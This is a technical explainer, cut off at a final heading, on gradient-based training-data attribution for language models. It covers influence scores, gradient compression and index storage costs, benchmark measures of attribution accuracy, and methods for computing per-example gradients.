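# Compressing and storing per-example gradients for training-data attribution

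## Gradient-based data attribution and the storage problem

Training-data attribution identifies which training examples influenced a particular output of a machine-learning model. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. Repeating this for each of several million documents is prohibitively expensive for a large language model, since even one training run is a major expense. Gradient-based methods estimate the effect from one trained model, using derivatives of the kind computed in training. Researchers use these estimates to find mislabelled data, trace unwanted behaviour to its source and choose data for fine-tuning. Some have also proposed them as a basis for paying the people who wrote the text.

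The underlying mathematics is short and comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, but the gradients are hard to store. The gradient for one training example has as many entries as the model has parameters, so a few hundred words of text produce gigabytes of numbers.

### One gradient per example

Take a trained model with $p$ parameters, written as a vector $\theta$, and a training set of $N$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$. The loss $L(z_i, \theta)$ is a number that is large when the model predicts example $z_i$ badly. For a language model an example is usually a passage of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss adds up, over those tokens, how improbable the model found each one given the text before it. The per-example gradient is

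$$g_i = \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta) \in \mathbb{R}^p .$$

Each entry is the rate at which the loss on that passage changes as one parameter increases. The vector has $p$ entries regardless of the passage's length, because the contributions of the $T$ tokens are added together. Ordinary training averages gradients over a batch of examples and discards the average after each update, but attribution requires a separate gradient for each example.

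The output to be explained also has a gradient, the query gradient $g_q = \nabla_\theta f(\theta)$, which is again a vector of $p$ numbers. Here $f(\theta)$ is a number that describes the output, usually the loss on it. For example, $f(\theta)$ could be the loss on the word "Detroit" after a prompt about where Cadillac was founded.

### The gradient dot product

Suppose the model takes one small step of gradient descent on training example $z_i$, with step size $\eta$. The parameters move from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_i$. To first order, the query loss then changes by

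$$f(\theta - \eta g_i) - f(\theta) \approx -\eta \, g_q^\top g_i .$$

The gradient dot product $g_q^\top g_i$ estimates, up to the factor $\eta$, how much one training step on $z_i$ lowers the query loss. A negative value means the step is predicted to raise that loss.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds a method called TracIn on this approximation. TracIn adds up the dot products over the training steps that used the example or, to save compute, over a handful of saved checkpoints. On a small digit classifier, the first-order estimate for a training step had a correlation of 0.978 with the measured change in loss, so the approximation is good as long as the steps are small.

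### The influence score and the curvature matrix

A dot product describes only one training step, while the influence score also accounts for how the rest of the training set would then change the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the score from statistics into modern machine learning, and its derivation is short.

Give example $z_i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average training loss, and let the parameters settle at the new minimum, $\theta + \Delta$. At a minimum the gradient is zero. Expanding that condition around the old minimum, where the gradient of the average loss was also zero, and keeping only the terms of first order in $\epsilon$ leaves

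$$0 \approx \epsilon\, g_i + H \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} g_i ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Deleting the example amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/N$. The deletion therefore changes the query loss by about $\frac{1}{N}\, g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i$. The factor $1/N$ is the same for every example and does not affect a ranking, so the usual definition of the influence score drops it:

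$$\mathcal{I}(i, q) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i .$$

(Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front, because they define the score by adding weight and not by removing it.)

The inverse matters because the other examples hold the parameters in place more firmly in some directions than in others. Koh and Liang call this the examples' "resistance". In a made-up case with two parameters, the curvature is 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and $g_q = (1, 1)$. Example A has gradient $(2, 0)$ and example B has $(0, 1)$. A has the larger dot product with $g_q$, 2 compared with 1 for B, but its influence score is only 0.02, compared with 1 for B, because the rest of the data holds the first parameter nearly fixed.

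Something similar happens with real data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and dropped the inverse Hessian from the formula. Every training image of a 7 then appeared to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and the products all had the same sign. With the Hessian restored, many of those 7s turned out to be harmful.

For a neural network the exact Hessian is unusable. With 8 billion parameters it would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. It can also have zero or negative eigenvalues, because training rarely stops at a true minimum, and then the inverse either fails to exist or gives some directions the wrong sign. Practitioners substitute a curvature matrix, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues. The usual starting point is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the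 network's outputs and ignores the curvature of the network itself. For the standard language-model loss this equals an average of products $g g^\top$ of gradients, with the labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Many systems take the actual training labels instead and write

$$H \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top = \frac{1}{N} G^\top G ,$$

where the rows of $G$ are the per-example gradients. The approximation is convenient, since a system that is computing those gradients anyway gets the curvature almost for free. From here on $H$ stands for a curvature matrix of this general kind.

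### Damping

A sum of $N$ such products has rank at most $N$. With a million examples and 8 billion parameters, more than 99.9 per cent of all directions have no measured curvature at all, and $H$ has no inverse. The remedy is to add a constant $\lambda > 0$, the damping, to the diagonal:

$$\mathcal{I}(i, q) = g_q^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1} g_i .$$

Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the score now divides by $\sigma + \lambda$ instead of $\sigma$. A small $\lambda$ still gives flat directions very large weight. As $\lambda$ grows much larger than the curvature, the score approaches the gradient dot product divided by $\lambda$. In the two-parameter example, the order of A and B flips back once $\lambda$ passes 98. Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are not always comparable. For instance, *LoRIF* (Li, Le et al., 2026) leaves out the $1/N$ in front of $G^\top G$, so its $\lambda$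 must be $N$ times larger to produce the same ranking.

Damping also changes what the score estimates. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out that damping is equivalent to a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$ on moving the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. They found that influence scores matched actual retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks. Most of the mismatch had three causes: retraining starts from scratch while the formula starts from the trained weights, the penalty keeps the parameters close to those weights, and the original training had not converged. The scores did agree closely with the effect of removing an example while holding the model's predictions and parameters near their current values.

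That is a weaker claim than one about what would have happened without the document, though Bae and colleagues argue that it is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. Pruthi and colleagues raise an objection that applies even to a perfect estimate of deletion's effect. If the training set contains two copies of a text, deleting one changes almost nothing, however much the pair mattered. Therefore, neither the dot product nor the influence score is a ground truth, and tests of a compressed version compare it with either retrained models or the uncompressed score.

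### Building an index and querying it

Koh and Liang's procedure requires a new computation over the training set for each query. It solves for $H^{-1} g_q$ and then takes its dot product with the gradient of every training example. This is practical for the 55,000 digit images on which they tested it. For a language model, computing all the training gradients once takes about as much compute as one epoch of training (one full pass through the data). For pretraining, that often costs more than a million dollars, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). Most users can't afford to repeat it for every new batch of queries.

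Because $g_i$ does not depend on the query, a system can compute it once and store it. *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a cache stage followed by an attribute stage.

1. The indexing pass runs through the training data once. For each example it computes $g_i$, reduces it to a shorter vector $\tilde g_i$ of $k$ numbers and writes that to disk. The stored vectors together form the gradient index. From the same vectors the program builds a small curvature matrix $\tilde H$, which has $k \times k$ entries instead of $p \times p$.
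2. For each query the program computes $g_q$, puts it through the same reduction to get $\tilde g_q$, evaluates $\tilde g_q^\top (\tilde H + \lambda I)^{-1} \tilde g_i$ for every $i$, and sorts.

Hu and colleagues apply the inverse to the training vectors before any query arrives. Applying it to the query instead gives the same score and allows $\lambda$ to be adjusted later. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) works out conditions under which inverting the small matrix gives nearly the same scores as inverting the large one.

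An index is valid for only one set of trained weights, because further training changes every $g_i$. A method that sums over several checkpoints, such as TracIn, needs a stored vector for each checkpoint. The reduction also has to be fixed before the queries are known. Compressing for a particular query can be very effective, but the next query would then require all the training gradients again, as Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*.

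### The arithmetic of storage

A half-precision number takes two bytes, so a full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB per training example, and gradients for a million examples take 16 petabytes. Gradient size is proportional to the number of parameters. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) gives about 2 GB per example for the smallest of the open OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion parameters, and 62 GB for the largest, with 32 billion.

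Chang and colleagues used $k = 65{,}536$ coordinates per example for their 8-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. At four bytes per coordinate, each example would take about 262 kilobytes.

| | Numbers per example | One example | 1 million examples | 365 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, 2 bytes per number | 8 billion | 16 GB | 16 PB | 5.8 EB |
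| Compressed gradient, 4 bytes per number | 65,536 | 262 kB | 262 GB | 96 TB |

The compressed index is about 61,000 times smaller, because it holds 122,000 times fewer numbers but uses twice as many bytes for each. Chang and colleagues report 87 TB for their index of C4, which agrees with the table if they counted in binary terabytes of $2^{40}$ bytes. A C4 passage averages about 440 tokens, which fit in less than 2 kB, so the compressed gradient is still about 150 times the size of its text.

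Disk space limits what researchers can do at this scale. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues stopped at 65,536 coordinates because the index had grown too big, although accuracy was still rising. Choe and colleagues covered only a billion tokens of text, which took 3.5 TB, and say that storage, not computing power, was the limit. Loading a large index also slows scoring. In a test by Li and colleagues with 233,000 examples and 1,000 queries, scoring against an index of projected gradients took 211 seconds, 96 per cent of which was spent loading the gradients.

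### Where the size can come down

Storing a projection instead of the full vector predates large language models. In *Influence Sketching*, Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016) wanted to know which of 2.3 million program files had most affected a malware classifier. They multiplied each file's vector of 98,450 features by a sparse random matrix to reduce it to 5,000 numbers. Their classifier was a regression model, for which a per-example gradient is the feature vector times the prediction error, so projecting the features is equivalent to projecting the gradients. Scoring all the files took about an hour and a half. Deleting a random tenth of the training files and retraining lowered accuracy from 99.47 to 99.45 per cent, while deleting the same number of high-scoring files lowered it to 90.24 per cent.

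That method gave each file one score for its effect on the whole fit, without using any queries. In the appendices to their TracIn paper, Pruthi and colleagues describe a version whose results can be reused across queries. They project each training gradient with a random Gaussian matrix, store the result for all later test examples, and suggest loading the vectors into a nearest-neighbour search library. They also give a more efficient projection for a single layer, which uses the fact that the layer's gradient is an outer product of two short vectors.

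Later systems have found savings at six points between the training text and the ranked list:

- Computing: a program can exploit the structure of a layer's gradient so that the full set of $p$ numbers never has to exist in memory.
- Projecting: multiplication by a $k \times p$ matrix, random or fitted to the data, replaces $p$ numbers with $k$.
- Rescaling: dividing each coordinate by its typical size saves no space itself, but it stops a few very large coordinates from dominating the ones that remain.
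- Factoring: the projected gradient of a layer is still a matrix, and Li and colleagues store it as the product of two thin ones.
- Quantizing: each stored number can take fewer bits, down to the single sign bit that Heo and colleagues keep.
- Searching: a query can skip most of the index if a cheap test first picks out the likely candidates.

Combining several of these methods multiplies the savings. Heo and colleagues combine a fitted projection, rescaling and one-bit storage. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this reduces a gradient from 62.4 GB to about 116 kB, less than half of what Chang and colleagues stored per passage for a model a quarter of the size.

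## Measuring how much accuracy compression costs

A score from a compressed gradient index can be wrong for two unrelated reasons. Write $r_i$ for the effect on the query that retraining without example $z_i$ would reveal, $s_i$ for the influence score from full gradients, and $\hat s_i$ for the score from compressed ones, all in the same units. Then

$$\hat s_i - r_i = \underbrace{(\hat s_i - s_i)}_{\text{compression error}} + \underbrace{(s_i - r_i)}_{\text{estimator error}} .$$

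More disk space reduces the compression error but not the estimator error, which comes from the influence formula and the approximate curvature matrix it uses. Accuracy figures based on retraining include both errors. For models too large to retrain, researchers can often measure only the compression error.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether attribution scores predict how models behave when they learn from different parts of the data.

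1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training set, all the same size, usually half of the data.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output for the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the predicted output.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and again by measured output, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Without ties this is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (M(M^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks.

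The reported figure is an average over queries. In a small example with invented numbers, four training examples A, B, C and D have influence scores of 5, 3, 2 and −1, and A and B are near-copies. Six subsets contain exactly two of the four examples. For each subset, the output is the log-probability that the retrained model gives to the query's target.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured output | Measured rank | $d^2$ |
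|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | −1.9 | 3 | 4 |
| A, C | 7 | 2 | −1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 5 | 3 | −1.3 | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | 4 | 4 | −2.0 | 4 | 0 |
| B, D | 2 | 5 | −2.2 | 6 | 1 |
| C, D | 1 | 6 | −2.1 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so the LDS is $1 - 48/210 = 0.77$. Half of that total comes from the subset with both near-copies, because the summed attribution scores count their content twice, although the second copy added little to what the model learned.

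Now suppose that compression swaps the scores of B and C, giving 5, 2, 3 and −1. These scores are less accurate copies of the originals, yet their LDS rises to 0.94 because the compression error happens to cancel some of the estimator error. A higher LDS therefore doesn't prove that compression preserved the scores better.

Li and colleagues computed LDS for GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model, with 100 half-size subsets. They trained five models on each subset and averaged the outputs to reduce random variation, which took 500 training runs. EK-FAC scored highest, at 0.39. It works with full gradients and approximates each layer's curvature from the covariances of its inputs and output gradients. LoGra, the projection method of Choe and colleagues, scored 0.31 with an index of 575 GiB and 0.14 with one of 36 GiB, a drop due mostly to compression. Plain dot products of the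 projected gradients in the 575 GiB index scored only 0.06. Because the compression is the same as for LoGra's 0.31, the difference between those two scores comes from the formula.

Estimator error explains only part of the gap between 0.39 and 1. Some of the gap comes from leftover randomness in training, and some from the assumption that effects add up, which fails for A and B above. LDS is also a weak test of the top of a ranking. Each sum in the GPT-2 test included about 116,000 scores, so the twenty examples a user would read barely affect it unless their scores are very large.

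### Removing examples and retraining

A more direct check of the top of the ranking is to delete the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and measure how much the output changes. Choe and colleagues use this test alongside LDS and repeat the retraining with several random seeds. The test needs a control because deleting any data can make the model worse, and it also shortens training when the number of passes through the data is fixed. Comparing two methods that delete the same number of examples, or comparing one method with random deletion, controls for both effects.

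The test does not measure how well a method orders the examples within the deleted group. It can also miss a method's successes. If fifty documents contain a fact and the method finds thirty, the remaining twenty may be enough for the model to learn it anyway. Small differences between methods are also hard to detect. Li and colleagues deleted the top 128 of 232,585 training sequences for each of ten queries. Average perplexity (the exponential of the mean loss per token) rose by 0.87 for their own method and by 0.90 for LoGra, a difference well within the uncertainty. When they deleted a quarter of the corpus, the rises were 13.1 and 12.7, a difference barely larger than the uncertainty.

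Leave-one-out retraining measures $r_i$ directly by deleting a single example, but one example's effect is usually smaller than the difference between two training runs with different seeds. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the retraining with 50 seeds, using a corpus cut down to 1,024 sequences. They chose 50 sequences at random and, for each seed, trained one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models each missing a different one of the 50, for 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and data order, and the batch that lost a sequence had seven instead of eight.

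The average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.36 for LoGra and 0.40 for their own method. The published intervals, about ±0.012, account for the choice of queries but not the choice of the 50 deleted sequences. Both methods use compressed gradients, and the test included no uncompressed score, so it can't show how much compression lowered the correlations. The duplicate problem that Pruthi and colleagues raised also applies in full.

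### One extra training step

Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch score, which requires no retraining. It measures how much one more training step on a retrieved example changes the probability that the finished model assigns to the query's target, averaged over the retrieved examples. Li and colleagues save time by putting all the retrieved examples into one batch, 8 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 48 for a 70-billion-parameter model. They also set the learning rates by hand, so the scores for the two models are not comparable with each other or with those of Chang and colleagues.

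An extra training step on a text shows what more training on it would add, rather than what the model would lack without it. On the 7-billion-parameter model, LoGra, which uses a curvature matrix, scored 0.55 per cent and gradient dot products scored 0.41 per cent at the same projection size, even though the dot product approximates the effect of the extra step to first order. On GPT-2 small, tail-patch scores rose roughly in line with LDS across the gradient methods. This result from one small model is the main evidence for relying on tail-patch scores at larger scales.

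### Agreement with an uncompressed reference

Fidelity isolates the compression error by comparing the compressed ranking with the ranking from a method that uses full gradients. It only requires running the reference method on some candidates, so it works for models that can't practically be retrained a hundred times. Heo and colleagues ranked 1,000 candidates for each of 100 queries on models of up to 32 billion parameters, using EK-FAC as the reference.

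They report two figures. One is the Spearman correlation over all candidates. The other is NDCG@20 (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which looks only at the first twenty places:

$$\text{NDCG@20} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{20} m_t / \log_2(t+1)}{\sum_{t=1}^{20} 1 / \log_2(t+1)} ,$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the example in place $t$ of the compressed ranking is among the reference's top 20, and 0 otherwise. A wrong example in first place costs 14 per cent of the score and one in twentieth place costs 3 per cent. The order of the right examples makes no difference.

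If compression swapped places 1–20 with places 21–40 in a list of 1,000, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.9999, but NDCG@20 would be zero. NDCG@20 is the relevant number for someone who reads only the top results. A pool of 1,000 is an easy test, though, because picking the top 20 from several million candidates requires much finer distinctions.

High fidelity to the reference scores guarantees little about accuracy when the reference itself predicts the true effects poorly. If the compressed scores have a rank correlation $a$ with the reference, and the reference has a rank correlation $b$ with the true effects, then the compressed scores' correlation with the true effects lies in the range $ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$. For $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, that range is −0.04 to 0.76. Such extremes may be rare in practice, and in the GPT-2 tests of Heo and colleagues, configurations with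 higher fidelity generally also had higher LDS. Measuring fidelity also means treating every departure from the reference as an error, even one that brings a score closer to the true effect.

### Retrieving documents known to contain a fact

Another kind of test uses a query about a fact and checks whether a method ranks the documents known to state that fact above all others. With natural text, the result is uncertain because the model may have learned the fact elsewhere. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by inventing the facts. For their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, they fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on these invented facts and change one property of the training set at a time.

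In one task, each fact is a made-up function that returns the same made-up answer for every input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, in seven genres from tutorial to cheat sheet, and none of them uses the wording of the test question ("The output of f(67) is"). In the other task, a rule sends objects to one of two queues according to a single property. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and any other suitcase to the Cedar queue. The main experiments use 50 facts, with 1 to 50 documents each. Accuracy is measured by Recall@N, the fraction of the $N$ documents stating a fact that rank in the top $N$. Random ranking gives 0.02.

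The table shows results for the function task. TRAK flattens the whole gradient, projects it into a smaller space with a random matrix, and applies an inverse curvature matrix there. BM25 is a keyword-matching formula from search engines and uses no gradients.

| Method | Numbers per gradient | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 129.9 million (full) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
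| Dot product | 129.9 million (full) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Dot product | 126,976 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoGra | 126,976 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| TRAK | 126,976 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| TRAK | 4,000 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| BM25 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(A full gradient has only 129.9 million entries here because the fine-tuning trains small adapter matrices, and attribution uses only those.)

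Much of TRAK's drop from 0.88 to 0.07 is compression error, because the same method with 32 times as many coordinates still finds half of the documents at $N = 50$. EK-FAC's drop from 0.70 to 0.45 can't be compression error, because EK-FAC used full gradients. Redundancy may not be the only cause, however. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, which meant 200 passes over each document at $N = 1$ but only four at $N = 50$.

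Yu and colleagues then added one distractor for each real document, a single line that pairs a different function with the same answer in exactly the format of the test question. TRAK fell to 0.01 or below at every $N$ and EK-FAC to between 0.01 and 0.18, while BM25 stayed at 0.89 or above. On the routing task, no gradient method scored above 0.32, and BM25 again had a perfect score.

This task is easy for BM25 because the function names and property words occur in both the question and the right documents. The benchmark's definition of a right answer also differs slightly from what an influence score measures. Training on a distractor may well make the model more likely to give that answer after that phrasing, in which case a high influence score for the distractor is not simply a mistake.

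### Why the uncompressed scores failed

Most of the failure comes from how the loss weights the tokens of a document. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The usual loss is $-\log p$. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their derivatives with respect to $p$ are $-\frac{1}{p}$ and $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

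The usual loss scales a token's log-odds gradient by 0.01 if the model predicts the token with 99 per cent confidence, but by 0.7 if the model predicts it with 30 per cent confidence, as it might for a piece of formatting. After fine-tuning, the tokens that state the fact are often the ones the model predicts most confidently, so they contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient.

Yu and colleagues took gradients of the log-odds and scored each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. In one model with distractors and $N = 50$, the recall of the full-gradient dot product was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with token selection alone, 0.35 with the log-odds alone and 1.00 with both. Averaged over all tasks and settings, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods to which both applied.

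Token selection matters less than that example suggests. Without distractors, the new loss alone raised the dot product's average recall on the function task from 0.07 to 0.99. With distractors, document length was part of the problem, because the standard score divides by the number of tokens and so favours 12-token distractors over real documents of about 240 tokens. Summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised EK-FAC's average recall with the new loss from 0.18 to 0.99.

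A removal test on natural text supports replacing the usual loss with log-odds, but not selecting tokens. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on FTRACE-TREX, a collection of 1.56 million training examples annotated with the facts they state. They picked 50 facts, deleted 11,522 examples selected with an attribution method, and retrained the model. Deleting the examples selected with EK-FAC lowered accuracy on the 50 facts by 30 points with the usual loss and by 44 with log-odds. For TRAK, the drops were 8 and 40 points. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference.

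Deleting every example annotated as stating one of the facts, also 11,522 in total, lowered accuracy by just 9 points. Deleting the examples BM25 chose, which included 76 per cent of the annotated ones, lowered it by 15 points. So on natural text, a method that is good at finding documents that state a fact can still be poor at finding the ones the model depends on.

### Consequences for a stored index

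Compression can look harmless simply because the score it preserves is bad. The dot product shows this well, since Yu and colleagues ran it on both full and projected gradients. These are average recalls:

| Task | Full, usual score | Projected, usual score | Full, both changes | Projected, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
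| Routing rules | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

On the routing rules, projection seems to lower recall by one percentage point under the usual score. Under the improved score, it lowers recall by 15 points, or about half. A compression method that passes tests with one scoring formula may need retesting when the formula changes.

The loss also has to be chosen before indexing. The usual gradient of a document is a sum $\sum_t (1-p_t)\,u_t$, where $u_t$ is the log-odds gradient of token $t$. If the index stores only this sum, it is too late to divide each term by its own $1-p_t$. An index of log-odds gradients takes no more space than an ordinary one.

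Selecting tokens takes more computation or storage, because a single vector per document doesn't preserve the separate token scores. Yu and colleagues recovered the scores by running the documents through the model a second time, which took about half of the computing time for the projected methods on 2,500 documents. Storing every token's contribution instead would make the index 30 times larger. In their set-up, a projected gradient has 256 numbers per layer, and each token's contribution is the product of two 16-number vectors. Storing both vectors for each of 240 tokens would take 7,680 numbers per layer.

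## Computing one gradient per training example

Standard training software doesn't return the separate gradients that an indexing pass needs. Given a batch of 32 passages, PyTorch and JAX return a single gradient, the sum or average over all 32. *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (2019) shows this for a linear regression with four weights and two examples, where TensorFlow returns the four numbers of the summed gradient instead of the eight numbers of the two separate gradients.

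### Why backpropagation returns a sum

Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back towards the input. Each example has its own activations and derivatives, so the examples are combined only in the gradients of the weights, which they all share. Roulet and Agarwala (2025), in *Per-example Gradients*, describe the forward pass as copying each weight matrix to every example. The derivative of copying is addition, so the backward pass adds up the copies' gradients.

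A program can't simply skip adding the gradients across examples, because in a linear layer the addition happens inside a matrix multiplication. The framework stacks the layer's inputs for the whole batch as the rows of one matrix and the derivatives at its outputs as the rows of another. It then multiplies the transpose of one by the other, which sums over the rows without storing the separate gradients in memory.

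### Three ways to keep the examples apart

The simplest way is to run one example at a time. This takes the same arithmetic as running a batch, but *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026), which uses per-example derivatives for a different purpose, notes that single examples leave most of the GPU idle. Less of the GPU sits idle with long passages, since 512 tokens give each layer 512 vectors to process at once.

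Vectorized differentiation turns a function that computes one example's gradient into one that computes the gradients of a whole batch in parallel. JAX calls this operation vmap, and *torch.func Whirlwind Tour* (2025) describes the same tool for PyTorch. It works best on functions without side effects, according to PyTorch's tutorial on per-sample gradients. Its main drawback is memory use. Eight half-precision gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model take 128 GB, and each example in the batch also needs memory for its own activations.

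A program can avoid using most of that memory if it processes each layer's gradients as soon as it computes them, then discards them. Roulet and Agarwala computed the average squared per-example gradient of a 1.2-billion-parameter transformer with vmap, and peak memory was almost the same as in ordinary training. The activations saved during the forward pass take up the most memory, and as the backward pass frees them, that space can briefly hold one layer's per-example gradients. An indexing pass can save memory the same way if it compresses each layer's gradients immediately. In Roulet and Agarwala's tests on networks other than transformers, memory rose by up to a factor of two, and some runs took much longer.

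Hooks avoid differentiating each example separately. A hook is a function that the framework runs whenever a chosen layer finishes its forward or backward step. One hook records the layer's inputs and another records the derivatives at its outputs. Ordinary backpropagation already computes both, and both still have one entry per example. LogIX, the software that Choe and colleagues released with LoGra, works this way. So does dattri-LLM, an attribution library presented as a wrapper around an existing training loop (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

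If the loss is an average over $B$ examples, every derivative a hook records is $B$ times too small. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, correct for this by multiplying squared norms by $B^2$. Without a correction, examples from a smaller final batch would get inflated scores. The backward pass also computes the batch's summed weight gradient, which attribution from a finished model never uses. dattri-LLM can skip that step, and Liu and colleagues found that keeping it made attribution take 7 to 19 per cent longer.

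### The gradient of a linear layer

Most of a transformer's parameters belong to linear layers, and the two recorded quantities determine such a layer's gradient exactly. Let $W$ be a weight matrix with $n_o$ rows and $n_i$ columns. At token position $t$, the layer turns the input activation $a_t$ into $z_t = W a_t$. Write $\delta_t = \partial L / \partial z_t$ for the output gradient, a vector of $n_o$ numbers. If $W$ changes by a small matrix $dW$, each output moves by $dW\,a_t$, and the loss changes by

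$$dL = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t^\top\, dW\, a_t = \sum_{r,c} \Big( \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_{t,r}\, a_{t,c} \Big)\, dW_{rc} .$$

The bracket is the derivative with respect to the weight in row $r$ and column $c$, so

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, a_t^\top .$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix that contains every product of an entry of $\delta_t$ with an entry of $a_t$. A bias fits the same formula if the input has an extra entry that always equals 1. Convolutions fit too, with image patches in place of tokens.

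In a transformer, later predictions depend on earlier positions through attention, so $\delta_t$ includes the effect of position $t$ on the losses at later positions. The term for position $t$ therefore reflects more than the loss on token $t$. In fine-tuning data, for example, the prompt often has no loss of its own, but its positions still have nonzero output gradients because the model's predictions of the response depend on them.

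### Exact dot products from the factors

Now take a second passage with inputs $a'_s$ and output gradients $\delta'_s$. The dot product of two outer products splits into two ordinary dot products:

$$\langle \delta a^\top, \delta' a'^\top \rangle = \sum_{r,c} \delta_r a_c\, \delta'_r a'_c = (a^\top a')(\delta^\top \delta') .$$

Adding over all pairs of positions gives

$$\langle \nabla_W L, \nabla_W L' \rangle = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T'} (a_t^\top a'_s)\,(\delta_t^\top \delta'_s) .$$

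As a check with one token per example, let $a = (1, 2)$, $\delta = (3, -1)$, $a' = (2, 1)$ and $\delta' = (1, 1)$. The first gradient has rows $(3, 6)$ and $(-1, -2)$, and both rows of the second are $(2, 1)$. Multiplying the gradients entry by entry and summing gives $6 + 6 - 2 - 2 = 8$. Multiplying the dot products $a \cdot a' = 4$ and $\delta \cdot \delta' = 2$ also gives $8$.

For each layer, the program fills one table with the activation dot products and another with the output-gradient dot products, multiplies the tables entry by entry and sums the products. This gives the layer's gradient dot product, exact apart from rounding, without forming a weight gradient. The sum over all layers is the full gradient dot product $g_q^\top g_i$.

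### From gradient norms to private training

*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) covers the special case of taking a gradient's dot product with itself when the example has only one vector per layer. The squared norm of the gradient is then $\lVert a \rVert^2 \lVert \delta \rVert^2$, which takes on the order of $n$ operations per example for a layer of width $n$, instead of $n^2$. The stated purpose was to sample examples with large gradients more often during training.

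The method became important in differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. This training shrinks every per-example gradient that exceeds a maximum norm and then adds random noise to the sum. It therefore needs each gradient's norm but not the gradient itself. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) applied Goodfellow's method to this problem. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) extended it to sequences with the double sum above. Their procedure, called ghost clipping, computes the norms in one backward pass, scales each example's loss accordingly, and computes the sum of the shrunken gradients in a second backward pass.

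Ghost clipping used about a third of the memory of Opacus, a PyTorch library that forms the per-example gradients. With GPT-2 large on a 24 GB GPU, neither Opacus nor a JAX program using vmap could process even one example at a time, while ghost clipping could.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) applied the idea to attribution. Its "ghost dot-product" takes the dot product of a validation example's gradient with that of every example in a training batch, within a single backward pass. But attribution may use the same gradient in many dot products, and forming it once can then take less compute.

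### When forming the gradient is cheaper

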